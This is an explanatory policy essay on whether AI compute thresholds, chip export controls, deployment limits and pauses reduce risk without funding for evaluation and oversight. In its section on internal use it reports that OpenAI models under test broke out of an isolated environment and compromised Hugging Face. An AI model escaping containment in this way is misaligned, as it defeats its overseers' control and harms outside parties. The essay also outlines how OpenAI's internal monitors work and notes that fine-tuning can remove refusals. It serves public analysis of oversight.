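# Do limits on AI compute or deployment reduce risk without investment in evaluation and oversight?

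## What is restricted and what oversight capacity means

Governments and companies limit artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling exports of the chips it runs on, attaching legal duties to the largest models, withholding some models from some users, and occasionally halting work altogether. They fear AI-assisted hacking and weapons design, and systems that escape their makers' control. It is less clear whether such limits reduce those risks without investment in the people, tests, monitoring and legal powers needed to target the limits, enforce them and decide when to lift them.

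OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The US government also tightened its controls on chips that year and restricted some individual models. But the federal office that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

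### Compute, training and use

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, a figure used in both laws and proposed laws. Ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would take under twelve days. Export rules are mostly based on a chip's speed, because the total number of operations it performs depends on how much it is used.

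In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large body of data or succeed at set tasks. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into a development phase, which covers design, training and later enhancement, and a deployment phase, in which people use the model, often running many copies at once. Training uses more compute than any other step in development.

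That two-part scheme leaves out internal use, which mattered a good deal in 2026. Deployment here means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. Internal use means that the company runs the model itself, in training, tests or daily work, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success, largely involves running the model, often with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A rule that governed only public release would not have covered that test.

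Governments are more inclined to restrict compute than the other inputs to AI because it is physical. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute practical to govern: outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it from buyers, officials can measure it, and a few firms dominate key steps in chipmaking. They also warn that specialised models can be dangerous even if they use little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them.

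### Five types of restriction

Chip export controls limit who abroad may buy advanced AI chips and, more recently, who may rent them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against using foreign data centres to get round its chip controls (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

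A compute threshold places legal duties on developers that use more than a fixed amount of compute to train a model, but it does not limit the model's size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A hard cap forbids training above a fixed amount of compute, regardless of a model's test results. The nearest current example is a proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026), the bill would restrict systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, which makes it a temporary cap. The bill would also permanently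 ban superintelligence, but that ban is based on what a system can do rather than on compute.

Deployment limits govern who may use a finished model. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or release. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and running its frontier models internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

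A measure's legal label is a poor guide to the type of limit it imposes. The order on Mythos and Fable used export law, but it restricted the use of models, not chips. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a pause, a compute trigger, federal approval before deployment, and a push for export controls, so its parts should be judged separately. It also matters who imposes the limit, because a company that pauses its own work already has the logs and the model, while a government that orders the same pause may have neither.

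### Four functions of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the staff, money, access, technical methods and legal powers needed to evaluate, monitor, enforce rules, and decide when those rules should change. A government agency, an outside body or the company itself may have this capacity.

Evaluating means testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. The methods are not fully settled, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little human prompting. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent booking a flight, where a tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Reviewing every step takes more time and fuller access to records.

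Monitoring is ongoing observation of chips, training runs or model use to see whether people are following the rules and whether harm is occurring. In OpenAI's internal system, for example, automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text that the model produces). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring chips is closer to customs work and auditing, so skill in one kind of monitoring is not much help with the other.

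Enforcing means making people comply, by refusing a licence, stopping a training run or punishing a breach. An agency can delegate part of this work to private firms. Under the November chip rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If the data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government therefore doesn't have to visit every data centre, but officials still have to find out which suppliers asked their questions honestly.

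Deciding when to change a rule is the function most easily left out of budgets. It requires findings, a person or board with authority to act on them, and preferably an exit condition, which is a finding stated in advance that would allow someone to lift the restriction. Rules on chips do change quickly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and ten months later the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting. But these changes alone don't show that the decisions were based on findings. The government had the power to act in the case of the Anthropic model, and Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the tests seem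 to have had little influence on the decision.

Sastry and colleagues use a different division, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Their "visibility", the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI, covers both evaluation and monitoring. Their main argument also makes it harder to separate limits from oversight, because a rule about compute can itself produce information. The November rule, for instance, exempts US-headquartered recipients in the five new licence countries but requires them to report every month. Some restrictions therefore add a little oversight, if the government has staff to read the reports.

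The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each function a restriction needs in order to work at all.

| Restriction | Evaluating | Monitoring | Enforcing | Deciding when to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Little: the maker publishes a chip's speed | Much: where chips go and who rents them | Much: licences, customs checks, penalties | Review as chips improve and foreign supply grows |
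| Duties above a compute threshold | Much: testing is a large part of the duties | Some: honest counts of training compute | Some: power to demand documents and to fine | Review as developers get more from less compute |
| Hard caps | Little, except to choose the number | Much: large runs anywhere, including secret ones | Much: power to stop a run | Findings that would justify a higher or lower cap |
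| Deployment limits | Much: which models, which users, which safeguards | Much: misuse, shared accounts, stolen copies | Some: identity checks, orders to the developer | Fresh tests as safeguards improve or fail |
| Pauses | Little to begin, much to end | Some: whether the work has really stopped | Little for a voluntary pause, much for a legal one | An exit condition and someone to judge it |

The types of limit differ most in how much they depend on evaluation. An official can apply a chip control or a hard cap without testing a model, so a shortage of model testers is a much weaker objection to either than to a deployment limit. Both rely heavily on monitoring and enforcement, which also cost money.

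### The argument in four premises

The case against limits without investment in oversight can be set out as follows.

1. Someone must aim a restriction at the chips, models or users that carry the danger, and it takes evaluation to find them.
2. Someone must enforce it, which takes monitoring, staff and legal powers.
3. It must reach the dangerous activity, wherever that activity goes, and it takes monitoring beyond the regulated firms to know whether it does.
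4. Someone must lift or tighten it on evidence, which takes more evaluation and the authority to act on the results.

If all four hold, a restriction that arrives without oversight capacity will do little to reduce risk.

Each premise contains two claims, that a restriction needs a certain property and that the property takes oversight capacity, and a critic can dispute either. A critic of the first premise could argue that a limit broad enough to cover every large model hardly needs aiming. A critic of the second could argue that a government that controls a bottleneck in the chip supply may need few inspectors. The fourth premise seems irrelevant to a permanent ban, but even a permanent ban can need testers. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily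 modify to do so. Officials can't determine whether a model meets that description by counting chips.

The third premise concerns displacement, in which restricted activity moves to a place, product or actor that the restriction does not cover. After the United States first restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rented computing capacity to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could make up as much as a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. This third-hand estimate does not show that the controls failed, because US suppliers and the US government keep some control over rented chips that they lack over owned ones. It does show why the number of blocked sales is a bad measure of success,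 since customers can rent computing capacity instead of buying chips.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "little" in its conclusion. Limits and oversight could be complements, meaning that together they reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a limit alone could still do some good. The strong version of the argument requires showing that a limit alone achieves almost nothing or does harm.

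### Restrict first, build oversight first, or do both

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill would restrict AI first. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders said in an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. They worry that the danger could arrive before a competent agency does, so they prefer a crude limit now to a refined one later.

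The opposite order puts oversight first, on the view that officials who cannot tell what a model does will limit the wrong things and not know when to stop. Transformer's argument for giving the US testing centre more money, authority and influence supports this view, though someone could want a stronger centre without wanting limits to wait for it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre, La Nación reports. Some people are wary of both measures. The venture capitalist David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous model testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

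Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues for slowing AI development and investing in oversight at the same time. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, he argues for slowing the race while models are near the human level so that companies have time to test their models, check the models' work and improve their methods of alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on how people use the time. Wiblin also wants Congress to put proper funding for CAISSI into legislation that a president would find hard to veto.

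The bill's design is closer to Wiblin's position than its slogan suggests. The pause would last until a new federal agency is operating and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models, so ending it depends on oversight capacity being in place. If Congress passed the pause but never funded the agency, the temporary halt could end only through another act of Congress.

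## What it means for a restriction to work

People who say a restriction works may mean that it reduces the amount of a risky activity, lowers expected harm (the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability), delays harm, or buys time that somebody then uses to make the activity safer. A restriction can do any one of these while failing at another, so whether a pause that nobody can end has failed depends on what it was for.

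### Less activity, less harm, later harm

In 1989 Mexico City banned most vehicles from the roads on one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the number plate. In theory, this kept 460,000 vehicles a day off the streets. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used hourly readings from monitoring stations and found no evidence of an improvement in any pollutant. According to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, some drivers bought a second car with a different final digit on its plate. Others drove late at night or at weekends, when the ban did not apply, or took taxis, which were exempt and among the dirtiest vehicles in the city. Counting the cars left idle on their banned day would have made the policy look successful.

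Even a restriction that does reduce activity can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose developers carry out 100 large training runs in a year, and two of them account for nearly all the risk. A rule that stops 30 of the other 98 would cut activity by 30 per cent but barely reduce risk.

Reducing harm is also different from postponing it. A safeguard that blocks half of all attempts to misuse a model halves the expected harm without postponing any of it. Lockdowns in the Covid-19 pandemic mainly postponed harm. The World Economic Forum's *6 steps every country must take now to prevent coronavirus deaths* (2020) reports that World Health Organization (WHO) officials warned in March 2020 that lockdowns could only slow the virus, not eradicate it, and that their use was to give countries time to develop targeted measures. Governments can also waste that time. The WHO's director-general complained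 the same day that they had already missed an earlier chance to prepare. "We squandered the first window of opportunity," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *WHO Issues a Rare Public Scolding, Saying Countries Wasting Time*.

Delay adds risk in some circumstances. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a period in which AI speeds up AI research and people may lose control of the resulting systems. He separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If developers take the same steps more slowly, step hazard stays the same but state hazard accumulates for longer.

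Safety research can reverse that result, because in the model it lowers every later hazard. A short pause reduces the total hazard by roughly m·A − w for each month it lasts. Here m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for a month. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds w. (A pause that also stops people using the model would reduce w, which is one reason why it matters whether a pause covers internal use.)

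In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. This result is not evidence that pauses help, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose m so that a year's pause would reproduce the same example's estimate of 40 per cent under strict safety rules. As he points out, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan's model is more useful for showing that the case for delay depends on m being well above zero and on the current AI model not yet being very dangerous to keep running.

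### A model of remaining risk

The argument about limits and oversight is easier to follow with a formula:

remaining risk = activity × harm per unit × (1 − r·c)

Here r is the share of the activity that a rule forbids, and c is the share of the forbidden activity that people stop. If a rule forbids half of an activity and people stop 40 per cent of what it forbids, the activity falls by a fifth.

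Oversight can affect two parts of this formula. Monitoring and enforcement can raise c by catching people who ignore the ban. Evaluation can lower the harm per unit of whatever activity continues, for instance by finding a dangerous fault before a model reaches its users.

In this invented example, risk starts at 100 and a rule forbids half of the activity, so r = 0.5. Oversight alone would cut the harm per unit by 30 per cent. If a government adopts both measures, compliance with the ban is 90 per cent. The table shows the results if compliance without oversight would be either 40 or 90 per cent.

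| Share of the ban obeyed without oversight | Risk left by restriction alone | Risk left by oversight alone | Risk left by both | Cut from both together | Sum of the separate cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 80 | 70 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| 90 per cent | 55 | 70 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 45 + 30 = 75 |

If obedience to the ban is 40 per cent without oversight, the two measures are complements, because together they cut risk by 61.5 points, while their separate cuts add up to only 50. If obedience is already 90 per cent without oversight, they are substitutes, because the separate cuts add up to 75, more than the combined 61.5. In that case oversight can only make the remaining activity safer. The ban has already lowered risk to 55 points, so oversight removes 30 per cent of 55, or 16.5 points, instead of the 30 it would remove without the ban.

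The measures are complements if compliance (c) without oversight is lower than compliance with oversight multiplied by the share of harm per unit that remains (here 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent), and substitutes if it is higher. The size of the ban, r, does not affect this condition. Someone who believes that a few chipmakers could enforce a cap almost unaided is assuming a high c without oversight, while someone who expects smuggling and secret training runs is assuming a low one. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether compliance depends on oversight, which people can investigate for any particular rule.

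Substitutes can still be worth having together. In the lower row of the table, oversight reduces the risk from 55 to 38.5, which may well justify its cost. Economists usually define complements by small changes rather than totals, so two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, takes this definition from Milgrom and Roberts. The definition suits a government that already has some of each and is deciding where to spend next.

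The formula treats r and c as independent, but they probably aren't. *Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) models a firm that obeys a standard only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the saving from cheating. A stricter standard costs more to meet, so cheating saves more and inspectors must catch cheats more often. Each additional inspector also adds less to the detection rate than the one before. Spending on enforcement therefore has to rise faster than the standard.

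A government that tightens a rule without paying for inspectors can increase the risk it meant to reduce. For example, if it raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 but obedience falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the remaining risk rises from 80 to 84.

Immordino and Pagano also found that countries with stricter environmental standards tend to spend more on enforcing them. That fits their model, but richer countries can afford both stricter standards and more enforcement, so the correlation is weak evidence about what happens when a country adopts strict standards without spending more on enforcement. A shortage of inspectors doesn't always justify relaxing the rules. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had recommended doing so in most circumstances, but Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that their advice depends on the form of the penalty, which they had assumed to be a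 lump sum.

### Nothing alone and less alone

Two measures are strong complements if one does nothing without the other, and weak complements if it only does less. A school programme in Tanzania is an example of the strong form. Some schools received grants, some offered teachers bonuses tied to test results, and some had both. J-PAL's *More School Resources, Better Teacher Incentives, or Both to Improve Student Learning* reports that grants alone had no effect on what pupils learned, bonuses alone raised scores only on the tests that decided the bonuses, and the combination produced large gains on those tests and on separate ones.

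Lockdowns are closer to the weak form, since they did some good alone and would have done more alongside testing and isolation. In NDTV's *Lockdown Not Enough, "Find, Isolate, Test, Treat"*, the WHO's director-general said that lockdowns were reducing the pressure on health systems, but that "on their own, these measures will not extinguish epidemics."

In the upper row of the table, restriction alone achieves about a third of what restriction and oversight achieve together (20 out of 61.5). That shortfall is a good reason to fund oversight, but not to drop the restriction. To show that the restriction is useless, a critic has to argue that compliance without oversight is close to zero, that the rule covers activity that was never dangerous, or that the activity moves elsewhere and does as much harm there.

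### Displacement

Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that shifts to another time, place, target, method or type of offence, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*. Displacement is benign if the crime that moves does less harm than the original problem did, and malign if the move makes matters worse. In the Center's example of benign displacement, a police operation prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another, a net reduction of 50. Some of the displacement in Mexico City was malign, because many of the second cars were old and polluted more.

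In an extension of the invented example, a restriction stops 20 of 100 units of activity where it applies, but 10 of those 20 move to a place where each does twice the harm. The 80 units that stayed contribute 80 units of harm and the 10 that moved contribute 20, so total harm is still 100 even though activity has fallen by a tenth.

A restriction reduces total harm if the share of the stopped activity that moves elsewhere, multiplied by its harm relative to before, is less than one. At one, the restriction achieves nothing, and above one it increases harm, so better enforcement makes things worse. For example, if five-twelfths of the stopped activity moves and does three times the harm, total harm rises from 100 without the ban to 110 when people obey 40 per cent of it and 122.5 when they obey 90 per cent, although inspectors who watch only the regulated firms would record an improvement.

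For AI, the relative harm could be above or below one. As a guess, it is below one when a customer rents chips abroad, because the supplier can still cut the customer off, and above one when a developer moves its training to a country with no testing or incident reporting.

Displacement is not inevitable, though. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which included 572 checks for displacement. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks. The opposite effect, in which crime also falls outside the area or type of crime that the police targeted, appeared in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies where the amounts could be compared, the crime that moved to other places was usually less than the crime prevented.

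It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. According to the same page, offenders sometimes move to places where nobody collects data, so the figures may be too low. Displacement is also more likely among committed offenders who are after money than among casual ones. A shoplifter who takes the occasional item will not travel to a distant supermarket when the local one adds security. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake, or a government that wants a military advantage, is more like the committed offender.

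### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying activity by harm per unit works when losses add up, but it can mislead when a single event would be irreversible. Suppose that each of 100 independent training runs has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.5 per cent, and cutting the number of runs to 80 lowers it to 7.7 per cent, a reduction of about a fifth, as the formula predicts. If each run instead has a 5 per cent chance, the same cut lowers the overall chance only from 99.4 to 98.3 per cent.

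The result about substitutes also changes when each run is very dangerous. If people obey 90 per cent of the ban with or without oversight, and each run has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, restriction alone (55 runs) lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Oversight alone, which makes each run 30 per cent less dangerous, lowers it by 2.2 points. Together they lower it by 13.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because either measure alone leaves catastrophe close to certain. They are therefore complements even though oversight has no effect on compliance. People who disagree about how dangerous each run is may also disagree about whether limits need oversight, without either side being inconsistent.

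The formula also treats each developer's behaviour as fixed except for whether it obeys the restriction, but AI companies respond to one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each company considers only the part of the danger from its own speed that it would bear itself. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit that a rule binding everyone would bring.

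In this model, oversight looks weak without a limit on speed, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about limits without oversight. Audits can make companies safer, but they don't reduce what each company gains from going faster. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable lowers it to 4.1 per cent and lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. These figures again come from an illustrative scenario, and the common rule succeeds partly because Gan assumes that everyone obeys it. A real rule would need somebody to check how the companies were using their chips.

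Limits on chips can also affect a race between AI developers by changing prices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines what happens when a third party makes computing power cheaper for competing developers. The effect on safety depends on whether performance or safety improves faster with more computing power. A restriction that makes chips more expensive could therefore increase or reduce safety.

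Finally, the formula measures risk but leaves out what a restriction costs. In Gan's model of pauses, devoting all computing power to safety research before resuming development leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Many people would accept that trade if they believed the numbers. Mexico City's driving ban was a worse trade. It cost drivers over $300 million a year by the rough estimate in Resources, or about $130 for each vehicle owner, with no measurable gain in air quality. Hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations had shown that the ban was failing, yet the government extended it to Saturdays in 2008. That did not clean the air either, according to *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City*.

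## Compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger

The first premise is that nobody can target a restriction well without evaluation. Legislators have tried to avoid the need for evaluation by using training compute as a stand-in for danger. A developer can count the operations in a training run without knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

### Why legislators count operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to measure training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved. The parameter method works from the design of the model. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

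training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and its training tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training on each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure.

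Before training starts, there is no model to test, but a developer can already calculate how much compute the run will use and whether it will cross a legal threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds that large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only 12 developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

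The case for using compute as a stand-in for danger rests on two links, one from compute to capability and another from capability to harm. Research on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers use more parameters, data and compute, supports the first link. The second link is weaker. Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute doesn't track every risk and can't be used to measure precisely how harmful a model may be.

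Training compute is also harder to measure from outside the company. If a company publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI has to infer the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator therefore depends on developers' own figures, and some developers may hide training runs.

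### What the thresholds trigger

The EU threshold took effect first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set thresholds ten times higher. That figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
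| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; evaluation, including adversarial tests; steps to reduce systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A published report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, also a published safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use |
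| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Duties close to California's, with 72 hours to report a safety incident |

The EU has the most demanding testing requirements. As quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Act requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California mostly requires large developers to publish their own methods and follow them. All three laws use compute to decide which developers must run tests or provide information, so the thresholds direct evaluation rather than replace it.

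The EU can also change the classification of an individual model. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

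That argument can be challenged. A protein model may not be "general-purpose", and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as requiring both capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. Whichever reading is right, officials would have to examine what ESM3 can do. Under the Act, they can decide the easy cases by counting operations, but they need evaluators for the exceptions.

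### How the link weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. If the trend has continued in the three years since EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, developers now need about 23 times less compute for the same performance, with a range of 6 to 150 times less. Performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^23.

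At the low end of the range, a fixed threshold would only be dated, while at the high end it would be nearly irrelevant to the capability it was meant to catch. The estimate also measures how well models predict text, which is not the same as how well they can break into a computer network. For a skill that needs large models, the compute required may have fallen more slowly, or the skill may have appeared suddenly.

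A second way to get more from a small model is to use more compute when running it. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system on 1 per cent of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and it can detect when an attempt has succeeded. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. The training compute is the same however many attempts the model makes. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero.

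*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as one above it, which would undermine the use of thresholds. But it observes that performance can level off, and that a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times the usual inference compute until researchers find better ways to use it. Counting inference towards the threshold would create another problem, because the same model would then be above or below the line depending on how somebody used it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one attached any duty to inference.

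Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, makes it harder to decide how much compute to attribute to a model. A student model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would use about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, even if its teacher used a hundred times more. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Someone must still decide how much of the teacher's training compute to count toward the student's total, and the student's developer may not know how much the teacher used if it belongs to a rival.

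Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can change how dangerous a model is with very little compute. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals would probably cost a tiny fraction of that.

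These four routes weaken a threshold to different degrees. Officials can track algorithmic progress and adjust the threshold, at least roughly. They can partly address distillation by counting the compute used to train the original model toward the smaller model's total. Extra inference and fine-tuning that takes little compute are harder to handle, because they increase the danger after the training run that the law counts, and are often done by someone other than the original developer.

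Thresholds are still better at catching the first appearance of a dangerous ability than its later spread. The companies with the most compute can also use better algorithms, so a new ability will usually show up in a very large model before a small one has it. Specialised models such as ESM3 are an exception. A year or two of warning is much more useful if somebody tests the large model and prepares for smaller models with the same ability.

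### Whether to raise or lower the line

Developers keep training larger models, so a fixed compute threshold catches more of them each year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. That list is too old to serve as a count for late 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each model needs the same amount of testing, going from 33 to 165 means five times the work. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the paper's median forecast is 81 by the end of 2028, while a separate projection by Epoch AI puts the number of notable models at about 30 by the start of 2027.

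Several parties want the EU to raise its compute threshold, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, listed as 10^25 in September 2026. France and Germany pushed for an increase to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without new legislation. It had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping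 controls on tech giants*.

Algorithmic progress is an argument for lowering the threshold instead. On the estimate above, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability should have fallen from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would cover the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and is small enough to run on a laptop.

The two recommendations conflict because they rest on different ideas of danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. That makes sense if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before, or if defenders can use newer models to protect against older ones. It makes much less sense for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that model doesn't become safer when a stronger one appears. Counting operations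 can't show which kind of danger a model poses.

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made a well-known case against thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always bring more risk, and that thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made much the same argument. Cohere sells language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the ways around a threshold described above support much of the argument.

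Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as "one tool among many" in *Training Compute Thresholds* (not the European study of the same name). They think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because the two can work together. They also consider "effective compute" a promising measure. It adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as a reference method would count as 10^25. However, this adjustment requires measuring how much more capable the new methods make a model, which is a form of evaluation.

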